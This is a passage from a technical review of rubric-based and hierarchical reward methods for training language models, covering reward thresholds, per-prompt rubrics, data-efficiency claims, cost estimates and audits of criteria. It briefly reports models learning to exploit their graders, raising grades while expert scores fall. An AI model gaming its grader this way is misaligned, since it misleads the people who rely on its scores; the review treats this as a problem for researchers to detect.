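Here a is the aspect score, t is the threshold, and h is the overall score, rescaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For question answering, t is 0.6, which about 30% of answers exceed.

An answer with an overall score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, however accurate it is. An answer with an overall score of 0.7 gets 0.82 if its aspect score is −2 and 1.58 if its aspect score is 2. The sigmoid is always positive, so crossing the threshold always increases the reward. The aim is to make answers generally good first and then use the aspect score to refine them.

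This works like a priority order with overall quality at the top. A reward model scores that quality, so the method keeps much of the opacity that written hierarchies are meant to remove. If the reward model gave higher scores to short, confident replies, Reply A could land above the threshold and Reply B below it. Reply B would then get no credit for its safety advice.

Lai and colleagues' method of choosing the aspect makes this more likely. They generate two answers to each prompt and count how often each candidate aspect ranks them differently from the overall score. To stabilise training, they keep the aspect that differs least. But an aspect that often differs may be correcting a mistake in the overall score, and this test would discard it. In question answering, they selected factual accuracy over relevance, completeness and length. Using relevance instead gave similar results, with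 an average win rate of 55.4% against 54.7% for accuracy when GPT-3.5 Turbo served as an outside judge.

They tested the method on long answers to questions and on Spanish-to-English translation, training a small model for each task and averaging the results over three runs. In question answering, the two-level reward raised the share of factually correct sentences from 73.6% with the overall score alone to 75.2%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred its answers in 59.1% of decided comparisons. Training on factual accuracy alone also reached 75.2%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly preferred those answers to the two-level reward's (50.8% to 49.2%). The two-level reward scored higher than accuracy alone on the overall reward model.

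For translation, where the aspect was grammar, the average grammar error rate was the same as with the overall score alone, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the new translations better only 51.0% of the time. It rated the two-level reward's outputs better than those from a plain weighted sum by 54.0% to 46.0% for questions and 52.0% to 48.0% for translation, but both margins were smaller than the variation between runs. The results support adding a factual accuracy score to an overall one when answering questions, but they are weaker evidence for the threshold.

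### One list for everything, or a list for each prompt

Xie and colleagues and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* each use one hierarchy for every prompt within a task. The alternative is to write new criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o mini scored them, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that prompt.

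The fixed list had four generic criteria. An answer should be correct, complete, concise and useful. For the other approach, o3-mini or GPT-4o read a prompt and a reference answer and wrote a list for that prompt, usually with seven or eight criteria. Each criterion had a label that determined its weight in the sum:

reward = total weight of the criteria passed / total weight of all criteria

An essential criterion counts for 1.0, an important one for 0.7 and an optional one for 0.3. In the drug example, if the safety check is essential, the honesty check is important and the clarity checks are optional, Reply A gets 0.9/2.6, or 0.35, and Reply B gets 1.7/2.6, or 0.65. If the clarity checks were important instead, Reply A would score higher, 0.55 to 0.45. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the list and rate the answer from 1 to 10 at its own discretion.

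| Criteria | Composition rule | HealthBench-1k (medicine) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Judge's rating | 0.2489 | 0.3409 |
| Fixed generic list | Sum with equal weights | 0.2472 | 0.3485 |
| Written for each prompt | Weighted sum | 0.2559–0.2979 | 0.3030–0.3333 |
| Written for each prompt | Judge's discretion | 0.3107–0.3194 | 0.3662–0.3864 |

In medicine, the fixed list did no better than having no criteria, and the best result with criteria for each prompt was 29% higher. Part of that gap comes from the composition rule. With the same o3-mini criteria, switching from a weighted sum to judge's discretion raised the medical score from 0.2559 to 0.3107, a bigger gain than switching from the fixed list to either set of prompt-specific criteria while still using a sum. In science, the fixed list scored slightly higher than the prompt-specific criteria with a weighted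 sum, but the differences were within the variation between test runs.

Gunjal and colleagues think the judge does better when it can balance the criteria differently for each prompt. Mistakes in the sum may also have contributed to the judge's advantage. About 13% of the medical criteria describe pitfalls, and the sum adds 0.8 for each pitfall criterion an answer satisfies, on the assumption that satisfying it is good. Yet one published pitfall criterion, about treating severe acidosis, reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If this is taken literally, an answer would gain points for leaving out the risks. A judge rating the whole answer would be more likely to apply the criterion as intended.

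In a follow-up experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on other HealthBench prompts and removed the difference in composition rules by using judge's discretion throughout. The generic list scored 0.2898 and the prompt-specific criteria scored 0.3723, so writing criteria for each prompt does seem to help. Removing the weights from the prompt-specific lists made little difference (0.3756), which suggests that the weights have little effect when the judge has discretion.

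The comparison still favours prompt-specific criteria in two ways. First, their writers saw a reference answer. In the acidosis example, one criterion requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, which gives the judge the correct dose. No generic list could do this. In a similar experiment, criteria written without reference answers led to scores of 0.311 to 0.342, compared with 0.359 for criteria written with them. Without reference answers, prompt-specific criteria still seem better than the generic list, which scored 0.290, but by less. Second, HealthBench itself grades each answer against criteria that clinicians wrote for that prompt, so a model trained on similar lists has been trained with the kind of grading used in the test.

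The result is strong evidence against using a few vague headings as a reward. It is weaker evidence against a detailed global hierarchy, because the fixed list had no concrete checks and wasn't derived from feedback. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* provides some evidence that detail matters. Without a hierarchy, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 67.2% of image pairs. Agreement rose to 69.8% with a hierarchy built from one set of candidate criteria per preference pair, and to 74.4% with one built from twenty sets per pair. In the DPO results above, a fixed hierarchy also beat RLCF's separate checklists on three of the four measures, though those figures come from different teams.

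A global hierarchy will still work poorly where the quality of an answer depends on specialised facts. The bicarbonate dose belongs in a medical reference, because a hierarchy of values that included it and thousands of similar facts would be unreadable. The medical dataset has about 155,000 such criteria for some 20,000 prompts, too many for anyone to review the way people can review a list of 20 checks.

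A sensible compromise would keep the headings and their order of priority fixed, and let a model write the checks for each prompt. For the drug question, the check under the safety heading could name the risks of stopping that drug suddenly. People could then debate the headings and inspect a sample of the checks. None of these experiments trained a model this way. The checks could also stop matching what people meant by the headings, so a developer would have to test for that.

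## Judging the claim that a hierarchy needs less data

Builders of hierarchies often say their methods need far less human feedback than a reward model does. Xie and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim. Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% as a judge on RewardBench 2 using a hierarchy that Auto-Rubric extracted from 70 preference pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size, scored 78.20% after training on 26 million pairs. The advertised reduction in data of about 370,000 times is 26 million divided by 70.

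The division is correct, but the ratio treats everything the judge can do as a result of the 70 pairs, including what it could already do before it was given a hierarchy.

### What the 70 pairs add

Without any criteria, the same judge scored 74.37%, so the hierarchy added 6.54 points. Xie and colleagues also tried giving the judge five example preference pairs, principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, or a hand-written prompt that was adapted from Arena-Hard and uses no preference pairs. The averages below also cover RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

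| Evaluator | RewardBench 2 (%) | Average of four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B judge, no criteria | 74.37 | 81.84 |
| Qwen3-8B judge, five example pairs | 72.57 | 79.32 |
| Qwen3-8B judge, Arena-Hard prompt | 78.93 | 82.25 |
| Qwen3-8B judge, Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73 | 84.45 |
| Qwen3-8B judge, Auto-Rubric hierarchy | 80.91 | 84.60 |
| Skywork reward model, Qwen3-8B | 78.20 | 81.98 |
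| Skywork reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 86.50 | 90.93 |

The Arena-Hard prompt beat the Qwen-based Skywork model on RewardBench 2 without using any preference pairs. By the reasoning behind the 370,000 figure, its saving in data would be infinite. With larger judges, the prompt also beat the hierarchy on that benchmark, by 84.02% to 81.66% for Qwen3-14B and by 83.22% to 82.27% for Qwen3-32B. It is less dependable elsewhere. On the original RewardBench, it lowered the 8B judge's score from 92.93% to 85.63%, while the hierarchy raised it slightly to 93.50%.

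The 70 pairs therefore seem to produce criteria that help on a wider range of tests. But the older Inverse Constitutional AI method gained 5.36 of the same 6.54 points, and its four-benchmark average was only 0.15 points lower. The judge with no criteria was already within 0.14 points of the Qwen-based Skywork model on that average.

The five example pairs provide the best evidence for writing criteria down. Showing the judge raw choices lowered its score, while giving it criteria extracted from choices raised it, so putting choices into words apparently helps.

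The other Skywork model, whose name suggests that it trained on 40 million pairs, is much harder to beat. No judge that Xie and colleagues combined with a hierarchy matched its average across the four benchmarks. The closest was Qwen3-235B, which averaged 89.30% but has almost thirty times as many parameters as the Skywork model.

Even the 2.71-point lead over the Qwen-based Skywork model may depend on how researchers average the results. RewardBench 2 has six parts, and Xie and colleagues publish separate scores for them only for the 32B judge. With the hierarchy, that judge's six scores have a plain average of 79.39%, but its published overall score is 82.27%, presumably because larger parts count for more. If the Skywork figure is a plain average, the two models' overall scores were calculated differently, and the choice of method changes the 32B judge's score by 2.88 points, which is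 more than the lead. However, a plain average would also increase the 32B judge's gain from using the hierarchy rather than no criteria, from 6.72 to 8.51 points.

### What the judge knew beforehand

Both evaluators in the main comparison started from Qwen3-8B, and the counts of 70 and 26 million pairs exclude the data used to train that model. The judge makes more use of this earlier training because it still follows instructions and reasons in words, whereas a reward model outputs a single score instead of text.

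Changing the base model reverses the result. As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.80% on RewardBench 2 without criteria and 45.36% with the HelpSteer3 hierarchy. The Skywork reward model of the same size and family scored 86.50%, about 41 points higher. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their framework a "performance multiplier" that cannot replace a capable base model. The 45.36% score also relied on criteria written by Qwen3-32B, a model four times the judge's size.

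An older experiment suggests why prior knowledge can replace feedback. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, simulated agents learning human ratings of the morality of 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions, received a score based on those ratings, and updated its estimates. Each agent had a fixed table of how similar the actions were, so a penalty for one action also lowered its estimates for similar ones. Agents whose tables were closer to people's similarity judgements learned faster and took fewer immoral actions. A large language model has probably learned much of this human sense of similarity from its training text. Seventy pairs may then be enough to direct it to distinctions it can already make, but too few to teach those distinctions to a weaker model.

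The headline score also uses more computation for each judgement. On RewardBench 2, the judge wrote out its reasoning and gave ten verdicts per question, and the majority verdict counted. Xie and colleagues gave every prompted judge the same number of votes, and the hierarchy's advantage over using no criteria stayed at six to seven points as the number of votes ranged from one to thirty. Voting therefore doesn't explain what the hierarchy adds. It may explain part of the lead over Skywork's reward model, which scores each answer once. On RM-Bench, the judge voted only once and still beat Skywork's model by 5.68 points, but it was already 4.30 points ahead without the hierarchy.

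### Labels, training and the cost of each judgement

A hierarchy that needs fewer human labels is not necessarily cheaper, because it can save on labels and the computation for training a reward model while making each judgement more expensive. For example, *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a rule-based evaluator for images that needed 256 preference pairs, while older reward models used between 137,000 and 798,000. The evaluator required no reward-model training, only a few hours of refining the rules on four GPUs, but judging an image with it costs more than running an ordinary reward model.

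The saving in human labels is smaller than the headline ratio, because people did not label all 26 million pairs for Skywork. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage that gathered about a million pairs. People checked some of them under a strict protocol, using search engines for factual claims, and language models labelled the rest, using the human-checked pairs as examples. In the second stage, software filtered tens of millions of other public pairs without human supervision. The human labels therefore probably number a million at most, which is still up to about 14,000 times Auto-Rubric's 70. But much of the data was already public, so a developer who can download it would save little by needing fewer labels.

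Auto-Rubric also uses far less compute. It only runs existing models on 70 pairs, while Xie and colleagues report that training Skywork's model took 64 H800 GPUs.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how long two evaluators took to score the same 50 responses against a total of 385 written criteria. A Qwen3-8B judge that generated its verdicts as text took 9.84 seconds per response. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, took 0.62 seconds using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In a blind test on 100 prompts, people preferred answers from a model trained with the probe's rewards on 72 prompts and the base model's answers on 6. A developer could therefore keep written criteria and still judge responses quickly, but someone has to train the probe first.

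These timings can be used to estimate a rough break-even point. Suppose that a reward model needs 20,000 labels and 500 GPU-hours of training, while a hierarchy needs 70 labels and takes 5 GPU-hours to extract. Suppose also that the two are equally accurate, that labels cost $2 each, and that GPU time costs $2 an hour. A judgement takes 9.84 seconds with the hierarchy and 0.62 seconds with the reward model. All of these figures except the two judgement times are invented.

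The upfront cost is then $41,000 for the reward model and $150 for the hierarchy. Each judgement costs about $0.00035 with the reward model and $0.00547 with the hierarchy.

break-even = (41,000 − 150) / (0.00547 − 0.00035) ≈ 8 million judgements

The hierarchy is cheaper below that number, and the reward model is cheaper above it. Which one is cheaper therefore depends heavily on the price of labels. Lawyers' labels, for example, are expensive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) valued the time behind 3,069 legal annotations at about $48,500, or roughly $16 each.

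| Price of a label | Break-even with one vote | Break-even with ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| Free (public data) | 190,000 judgements | 18,000 judgements |
| $2 | 8 million | 750,000 |
| $16 | 62 million | 5.9 million |

One pass of reinforcement learning over 20,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each, takes 320,000 judgements. At that volume, the hierarchy is cheaper than the reward model if the developer would have to buy the labels, but not if suitable public labels exist. With ten votes and $2 labels, the reward model becomes cheaper during the third pass. The calculation also understates the cost of a judge that can only compare two answers at a time, because judging every pair among 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, while a reward model needs only 16 scores.

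### The answering model still needs training

A hierarchy replaces the reward model, but evaluating answers doesn't by itself change the ones users see. Xie and colleagues call their framework training-free, which is true of the judge, but they still used its judgments to train an answering model with DPO, for two epochs on two machines with eight GPUs each. A developer can avoid this training by putting the relevant principles in the answering model's prompt, as Xu and colleagues did, but the model then has to process them every time it answers.

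A judge that scores higher on a test also doesn't necessarily train a better answering model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several sources of labels. A Llama-based Skywork reward model did better on RewardBench 2 than the prompted judges, but using its scores made the fine-tuned models significantly worse in early experiments, so the researchers used Qwen3-235B as a judge instead. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) likewise found that evaluators with higher preference accuracy did not always train better models. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* result favours prompted judges, which gives some support to hierarchies. But if a test can rank evaluators in the wrong order for training, good scores on it are weak evidence that 70 pairs can replace 26 million.

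### Direct training with fewer labels

Skywork's 26 million pairs are weak evidence of how much data direct training needs. Xie and colleagues also list R3-Qwen3-8B-14K, another trained evaluator, whose name suggests about 14,000 training examples. It scored 82.10% on RM-Bench, close to the Skywork model's 82.60%, though it did worse on RewardBench (87.50% against 93.70%).

A judge model can also need less training data when it reads written criteria. In the CDRRM experiments, Liu and colleagues' judge model improved markedly as its training data grew from 1,000 to 3,000 samples, then levelled off. They think the criteria make the judge's task easier to learn. A developer could therefore combine a hierarchy with a few thousand training examples.

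Another way to use fewer labels is to choose the comparisons more carefully. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The answering model writes 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model has an ensemble of 100 slightly different scoring heads, each of which predicts which answer in a pair a rater would choose. The software then asks a rater to compare the pair whose predictions have the highest variance across the ensemble.

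If half the heads give answer A a 10% chance of being chosen and the other half give it 90%, the variance is 0.16. If every head gives A a 50% chance, the variance is zero. The rater's choice is equally hard to predict in both cases, but in the second every head already scores the answers as about equally good, so a label would add little information. One prompt in the paper asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

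After each batch of 64 choices, the software updates both the reward model and the answering model, so new comparisons use answers from the latest version. Adding a small positive constant to each reward signal prevents the collapse in performance that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier versions of this kind of training. They compared the new method with an ordinary one that collects all the choices on the starting model's answers before any training. The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result the ordinary method reached with 200,000.

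A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made these choices in place of human raters. It also measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's. Real raters may disagree in ways that a single simulator does not reproduce. The paper's larger claim, that the method would need a thousand times less data than ordinary training once it has a million choices, is an extrapolation. It extends the curve for ordinary training to a billion choices, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment.

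The tenfold saving is much smaller than the figure of 370,000, but it comes from a fairer comparison. Both methods began with the same model and learned from the same simulated raters, and Asghari and colleagues measured the quality of the answering model itself. Nobody has tested a hierarchy in the same way.

### Criteria in a prompt or feedback in the weights

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closer to directly testing written criteria against fine-tuning. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models acted as the experts, writing detailed feedback and a score for each answer they reviewed. A copy of the weaker model then graded answers during reinforcement learning, so the expert had to review only a few.

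Each method's result is the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, training Qwen directly on the expert's scores raised its stories' scores by 39 points, so a method that achieves 35% of that improvement raises them by about 14.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model with written criteria from expert feedback | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
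| Weaker model fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Written criteria helped Qwen a great deal, but with Haiku they did no better than the plain grading prompt. Showing the grader full examples of the expert's grading helped little, except when Qwen received separate examples for each story prompt. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern on RewardBench 2, where their hierarchy raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.54 points but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 0.20.

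The experiment also shows that a count of examples can be misleading. Each set of criteria drew on only ten graded answers, but the Qwen run used about 3,000 expert reviews. Most of these were used to choose between sets of criteria and to check whether the model had started to exploit its grader, meaning that its grades rose while the expert's scores fell. Auto-Rubric's 70 pairs include no such checks, and a developer who trains on a hierarchy would need some. Actively choosing which answers the expert should review, an approach similar to that of *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, made no difference to the quality of the written criteria.

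Written feedback was still valuable as training data. A Qwen grader fine-tuned only on the expert's scores became exploitable within 200 steps each time, while one fine-tuned on the full written feedback took much longer to become exploitable. This is a good reason to ask experts to explain their scores, even if the explanations are used to fine-tune a model. The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and human experts might give less consistent feedback than a language model does.

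Poor criteria can lower a reward model's score. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) used 5,000 preference pairs to train two reward models that reason in words before choosing an answer. They then gave each one criteria that its own base model had written for the prompt. The average score of the model based on Tulu3-8B fell from 55.0% to 52.8%, while the score of the model based on Qwen3-8B rose from 74.7% to 75.6%. Criteria from the larger Qwen3-32B raised the scores to 70.4% and 78.4%, respectively.

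A closer test used 300 difficult examples for which the base model had written both good and bad criteria. Without criteria, the Tulu-based reward model was right 50.3% of the time. Good criteria raised this to 58.5% and bad ones lowered it to 39.6%. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5 rated the criteria partly on whether they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. But the fall below 50.3% shows that bad criteria can lead a reward model to choose a worse answer than it would have chosen without them.

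C2 deals with this by training one model to write helpful criteria and another to ignore misleading ones. It raised the averages to 58.3% for Tulu and 78.5% for Qwen, but used about 2.5 times as many tokens as an ordinary judgement. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave the ordinary reward models the same number of tokens to use for voting, C2 still scored about two points higher on RewardBench.

Auto-Rubric is less exposed to this problem, because a larger model writes its criteria and tests them against human choices. One result from the C2 experiment also supports Auto-Rubric's approach. Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 pairs without criteria left its average slightly below the untrained model's (74.7% against 75.0%), so a few thousand labels may add nothing to a capable model on their own.

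### Do a few criteria explain most choices?

Xie and colleagues argue that 70 pairs, or 1.5% of their data, were enough because human criteria are few and repeat. The coding-rate stopping rule is weak evidence for this because it eventually halts anyway. Better evidence is that the 32B judge's score barely changed across five complete runs on different samples of pairs.

That stability fits their explanation, but it could also arise because a capable judge only needs a reminder to check facts and instructions before it decides, which many different lists could provide. The strong results from the Arena-Hard prompt support this second explanation, because nobody derived that prompt from these choices. If the reminder accounts for most of the benefit, a developer could write a page of sensible criteria in an afternoon and skip the preference pairs.

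Both explanations are less well supported outside general chat. On RM-Bench, the hierarchy raised the 32B judge's score by 6.63 points for chat but by only 2.60 for mathematics and 2.05 for code, and the score did not improve in one of the two safety categories. Xie and colleagues accept that specialised fields may need their own criteria.

A single task may need many criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that expert-written lists average 30.5 criteria per task on ProfBench, 16.6 on PRBench and 14.7 on HealthBench, whereas Auto-Rubric's HelpSteer3 hierarchy has 20 checks in total for all tasks. Criteria could still repeat across tasks, since two medical tasks could share most of their lists, but that would need evidence.

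A study of legal work gives another reason for caution, as it suggests that experts notice things in a comparison that a list of criteria misses. Yang and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work of three quality levels on 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then either scored single outputs against an expert-written list or compared two outputs directly. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the scores, and the comparisons took less than half the time. The two methods were much closer on individual judgements, with win rates of 66.9% for comparisons and 54.2% for scores. The lists may also have omitted the qualities that the prompts changed. Auto-Rubric's judge is in a better position than the lawyers who scored single outputs, because it sees the answers side by side.

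A proper test would start with choices by experts in a field such as law or medicine. Researchers would build hierarchies from 70, 700 and 7,000 pairs and train reward models on the same pairs, starting from the same base model. They would test both on new choices with equal computation per judgement, alongside a judge with no criteria and one with a page of advice from an expert. If criteria are few and repeat, the hierarchy's accuracy should level off early, well above that of both judges. If it keeps rising with more pairs, 70 was too few, and if the judge with the page of advice does just as well, the pairs were unnecessary. The researchers could also count how often each new batch of criteria corrects a wrong verdict from the earlier ones, which would measure repetition more directly than sentence similarity does. The 1,530 comparisons in *JudgmentBench* would be enough for a first attempt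 with 70 and 700 pairs, although they cover only 30 tasks.

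## Auditing a hierarchy and its decisions

A good benchmark score doesn't show which checks earned it, or whether another model would reach the same decisions with the same text. Finding out takes an audit, which can follow six steps:

1. Trace each check back to the feedback behind it.
2. Measure how often the check gives a verdict, how often the verdict is right, and how much accuracy the hierarchy loses without the check.
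3. Predict human choices that the builder held back.
4. Swap the composition rule and count how many decisions change.
5. Swap the model that applies the checks and count again.
6. Let people correct the result.

Cost is not a good reason to skip these steps. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) carried out steps 3 to 5 with six models on three datasets in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They estimate that the model calls behind their results cost about $250.

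### Tracing a check to its source

A moral graph is easy to trace because each card is linked to particular interviews. Auto-Rubric's criteria are harder to trace because its last step rewrites them. A builder could keep the preference pair that produced each criterion and have the model list the criteria it merged into each check. An auditor could then apply each check's final wording to the original pairs.

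In the prescribed drug example, this could show that a criterion about seeing a professional had been merged into a general check for recommending an action. Reply A also passes the general check, because telling the user she can stop is a recommendation, so the check no longer distinguishes the two replies.

Tracing also shows how much support a check has. A check that came from a single pair may reflect one rater's mood. If no pair led to a check, the language model generated it without support from the feedback. That check may still be good, but the builder shouldn't present it as something people asked for.

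### Coverage, precision and contribution

Xie and colleagues define three measures for a single check. Coverage is the share of held-out pairs on which the check gives a verdict instead of a tie. Precision is the share of those verdicts that match the human choice. Contribution is the accuracy that the whole set loses when someone removes the check:

contribution = accuracy of the full set − accuracy without the check

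A hypothetical audit applies four checks to 100 medical preference pairs. Two of the checks, "see a professional" and "ask a doctor or pharmacist", are near-duplicates that always agree. The composition rule follows the majority of verdicts. If the verdicts tie or no check gives one, a coin toss decides, and the pair counts as half a correct answer.

| Pairs | See a professional | Ask a doctor or pharmacist | Says what it cannot know | One paragraph at most | Expected correct |
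|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Right | Right | None | Right | 20 |
| 20 | Right | Right | None | None | 20 |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | None | None | 0 |
| 20 | None | None | Right | Wrong | 10 |
| 10 | None | None | None | Right | 10 |
| 20 | None | None | None | None | 10 |

The four checks together reproduce 70 of the 100 choices. Their individual results are:

| Check | Coverage | Precision | Contribution |
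|---|---|---|---|
| See a professional | 50% | 80% | 0 points |
| Ask a doctor or pharmacist | 50% | 80% | 0 points |
| Says what it cannot know | 20% | 100% | +10 points |
| One paragraph at most | 50% | 60% | −5 points |

The honesty check covers the fewest cases but contributes the most, because it is right in cases where no other check is. The paragraph check gives 30 correct verdicts and 20 wrong ones, yet the set of checks performs better without it. Twenty of its correct verdicts repeat what other checks had settled, and its wrong ones cancel out the honesty check's verdicts.

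The two professional checks show how contribution can mislead. Removing either one alone leaves accuracy unchanged, so an auditor who deletes every check with a contribution of zero would delete both, and accuracy would fall to 65%. An auditor can avoid this by deleting one check at a time and measuring again after each deletion.

A check's contribution also depends on the composition rule. If the rule follows the most precise check that gives a verdict, accuracy rises to 80%. The paragraph check then contributes +5 points instead of −5, because it no longer overrides other checks but still settles the ten pairs on which no other check gives a verdict. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the −5 is almost three points, so a real audit needs several hundred pairs.

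When a formula combines the verdicts, an auditor can work out each check's contribution from one saved table like the first one above. If a judge model reads the whole hierarchy and makes the decision instead, the auditor has to run it again for each check removed. A hierarchy of 20 checks needs 21 runs over the test set, including one with every check in place, and some of the changes in the judge's decisions will be noise.

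### Predicting choices the builder held back

Checks look better on the pairs that produced them than on new ones. In one set-up that Clifford and colleagues tested, the median principle had 100% precision on the training data but covered only two of the 520 pairs (about 0.4%). On 128 held-out pairs, it covered none, and average precision was 59%.

Clifford and colleagues separate three jobs that earlier work tends not to distinguish clearly. A discoverer reads the choices and proposes principles. An annotator applies each principle to a preference pair and votes for one answer, or abstains if the principle doesn't apply. An executor combines the votes, or the principles themselves, into a decision. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the executor is a judge model that decides at its own discretion.

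The three datasets were AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public collection of users' votes between chatbots. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, which gives 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, the researchers built a list of 30 principles, adding at each step the principle that most improved majority vote on the training pairs. These lists were flat, but a hierarchy has the same problem unless its builder also writes down a composition rule.

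The table shows how often each executor reproduced the human choice, averaged over the 18 combinations. ICAI+, which Clifford and colleagues introduce, is a refined way of discovering principles.

| Executor | Original method, training pairs (%) | Original method, held-out pairs (%) | ICAI+, held-out pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model's discretion | 66.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
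| Priority order, most precise principle first | 65.2 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Many small decision trees (LightGBM) | 68.8 | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| One decision tree | 63.2 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, majority vote scored 3.1 points higher than the judge model on the training pairs but 3.8 points lower on the held-out pairs. Anyone who tested only on the training pairs would have chosen the rule that did worse on the held-out pairs.

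Even the best result leaves about a third of the choices unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable, because people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, but the paper doesn't estimate how much. It also doesn't report how well a judge model does without principles, so it is unclear how much of the 65% comes from the lists.

The results also support the warning in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that quite different lists can fit the same choices equally well. On PRISM, a list that DeepSeek discovered reproduced 65.7% of held-out choices and one from GPT-4o mini reproduced 66.0%. DeepSeek's list favoured understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships. GPT-4o mini's favoured inviting the user to say more, giving detailed cleaning steps and offering practical advice on cash flow. Clifford and colleagues chose this pair because the scores were so close, so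 it may be an extreme case, but it is enough to show that an auditor can't use reconstruction accuracy to tell which list is true.

### Swapping the composition rule

When the researchers kept the 30 sentences of original principles fixed and changed only the executor, the judge model and majority vote agreed on 73.4% of held-out pairs.

With only two possible answers, exactly one executor is right whenever they disagree, so the average breakdown can be calculated from the accuracies above. Both were right on about 49% of pairs and both were wrong on 24%. The judge alone was right on 15%, and majority vote alone on 11%. The judge therefore corrected some of the majority's mistakes but also overturned many of its correct decisions.

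Clifford and colleagues attribute the disagreement to gaps in the text, which the judge fills with its own preferences. This probably explains most of the disagreement, but their published prompts suggest another cause. The judge's prompt includes the user's question, while the annotator's prompt has places only for the two answers and the principles. If the experiments ran as printed, the judge had information that the voting rules lacked, and some of the 26.6% reflects this. Repeating the experiments with the question in both prompts would settle whether it does.

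A decision tree is an easy executor to audit, though a small tree can't express a majority vote. It works like a flow chart. It starts with one check, follows a branch to the next check according to the verdict, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. Anyone can follow the path for a given pair.

A decision tree that follows the majority of five checks, each voting for A or B, can't settle on A until three have voted for A, because the rest might all vote for B. The tree's branches never rejoin, so each order of votes that could lead to a decision needs its own path, which takes 20 leaves in total.

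Clifford and colleagues prove a general lower bound. For an odd number of checks d, every leaf that decides for A must fix at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A. At most (d − 1)/2 votes then remain free, so the leaf covers no more than 2^((d−1)/2) patterns of votes. A has a majority in half of all patterns, which is 2^(d−1). Dividing one by the other gives at least

2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

leaves. For 29 checks, the bound is 16,384, and counting the paths exactly gives about 155 million. A priority order over 29 checks needs only 59 leaves, even when checks can abstain, because the tree stops at the first one that gives a verdict.

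Developers keep trees small so that people can read them and so that they don't overfit the training data. A small tree will therefore look like a priority order even when a priority order doesn't fit the choices. The results fit this account. With the refined principles, the single tree agreed with the priority order on 95.5% of pairs and with majority vote on 83.7%. LightGBM, which can approximate counting because it adds up many small trees, did about as well as majority vote. If a readable tree performs badly, an auditor should look for the fault in the tree before looking for it in the checks.

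### Swapping the model that applies the checks

Changing the annotator tests whether different models interpret a principle's wording the same way. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply them to the same held-out pairs.

For principles from the original method, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged that it did, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper's introduction reports the second figure as 73.0%, but the full results list 73.0% for the refined principles.

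Across repeated runs, the same model chose the same answer only 80.5% of the time, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0, which normally makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. The instructions may partly explain this inconsistency, because they required the annotator to be decisive and to choose the better fit when uncertain, so it had to produce a verdict on many borderline pairs.

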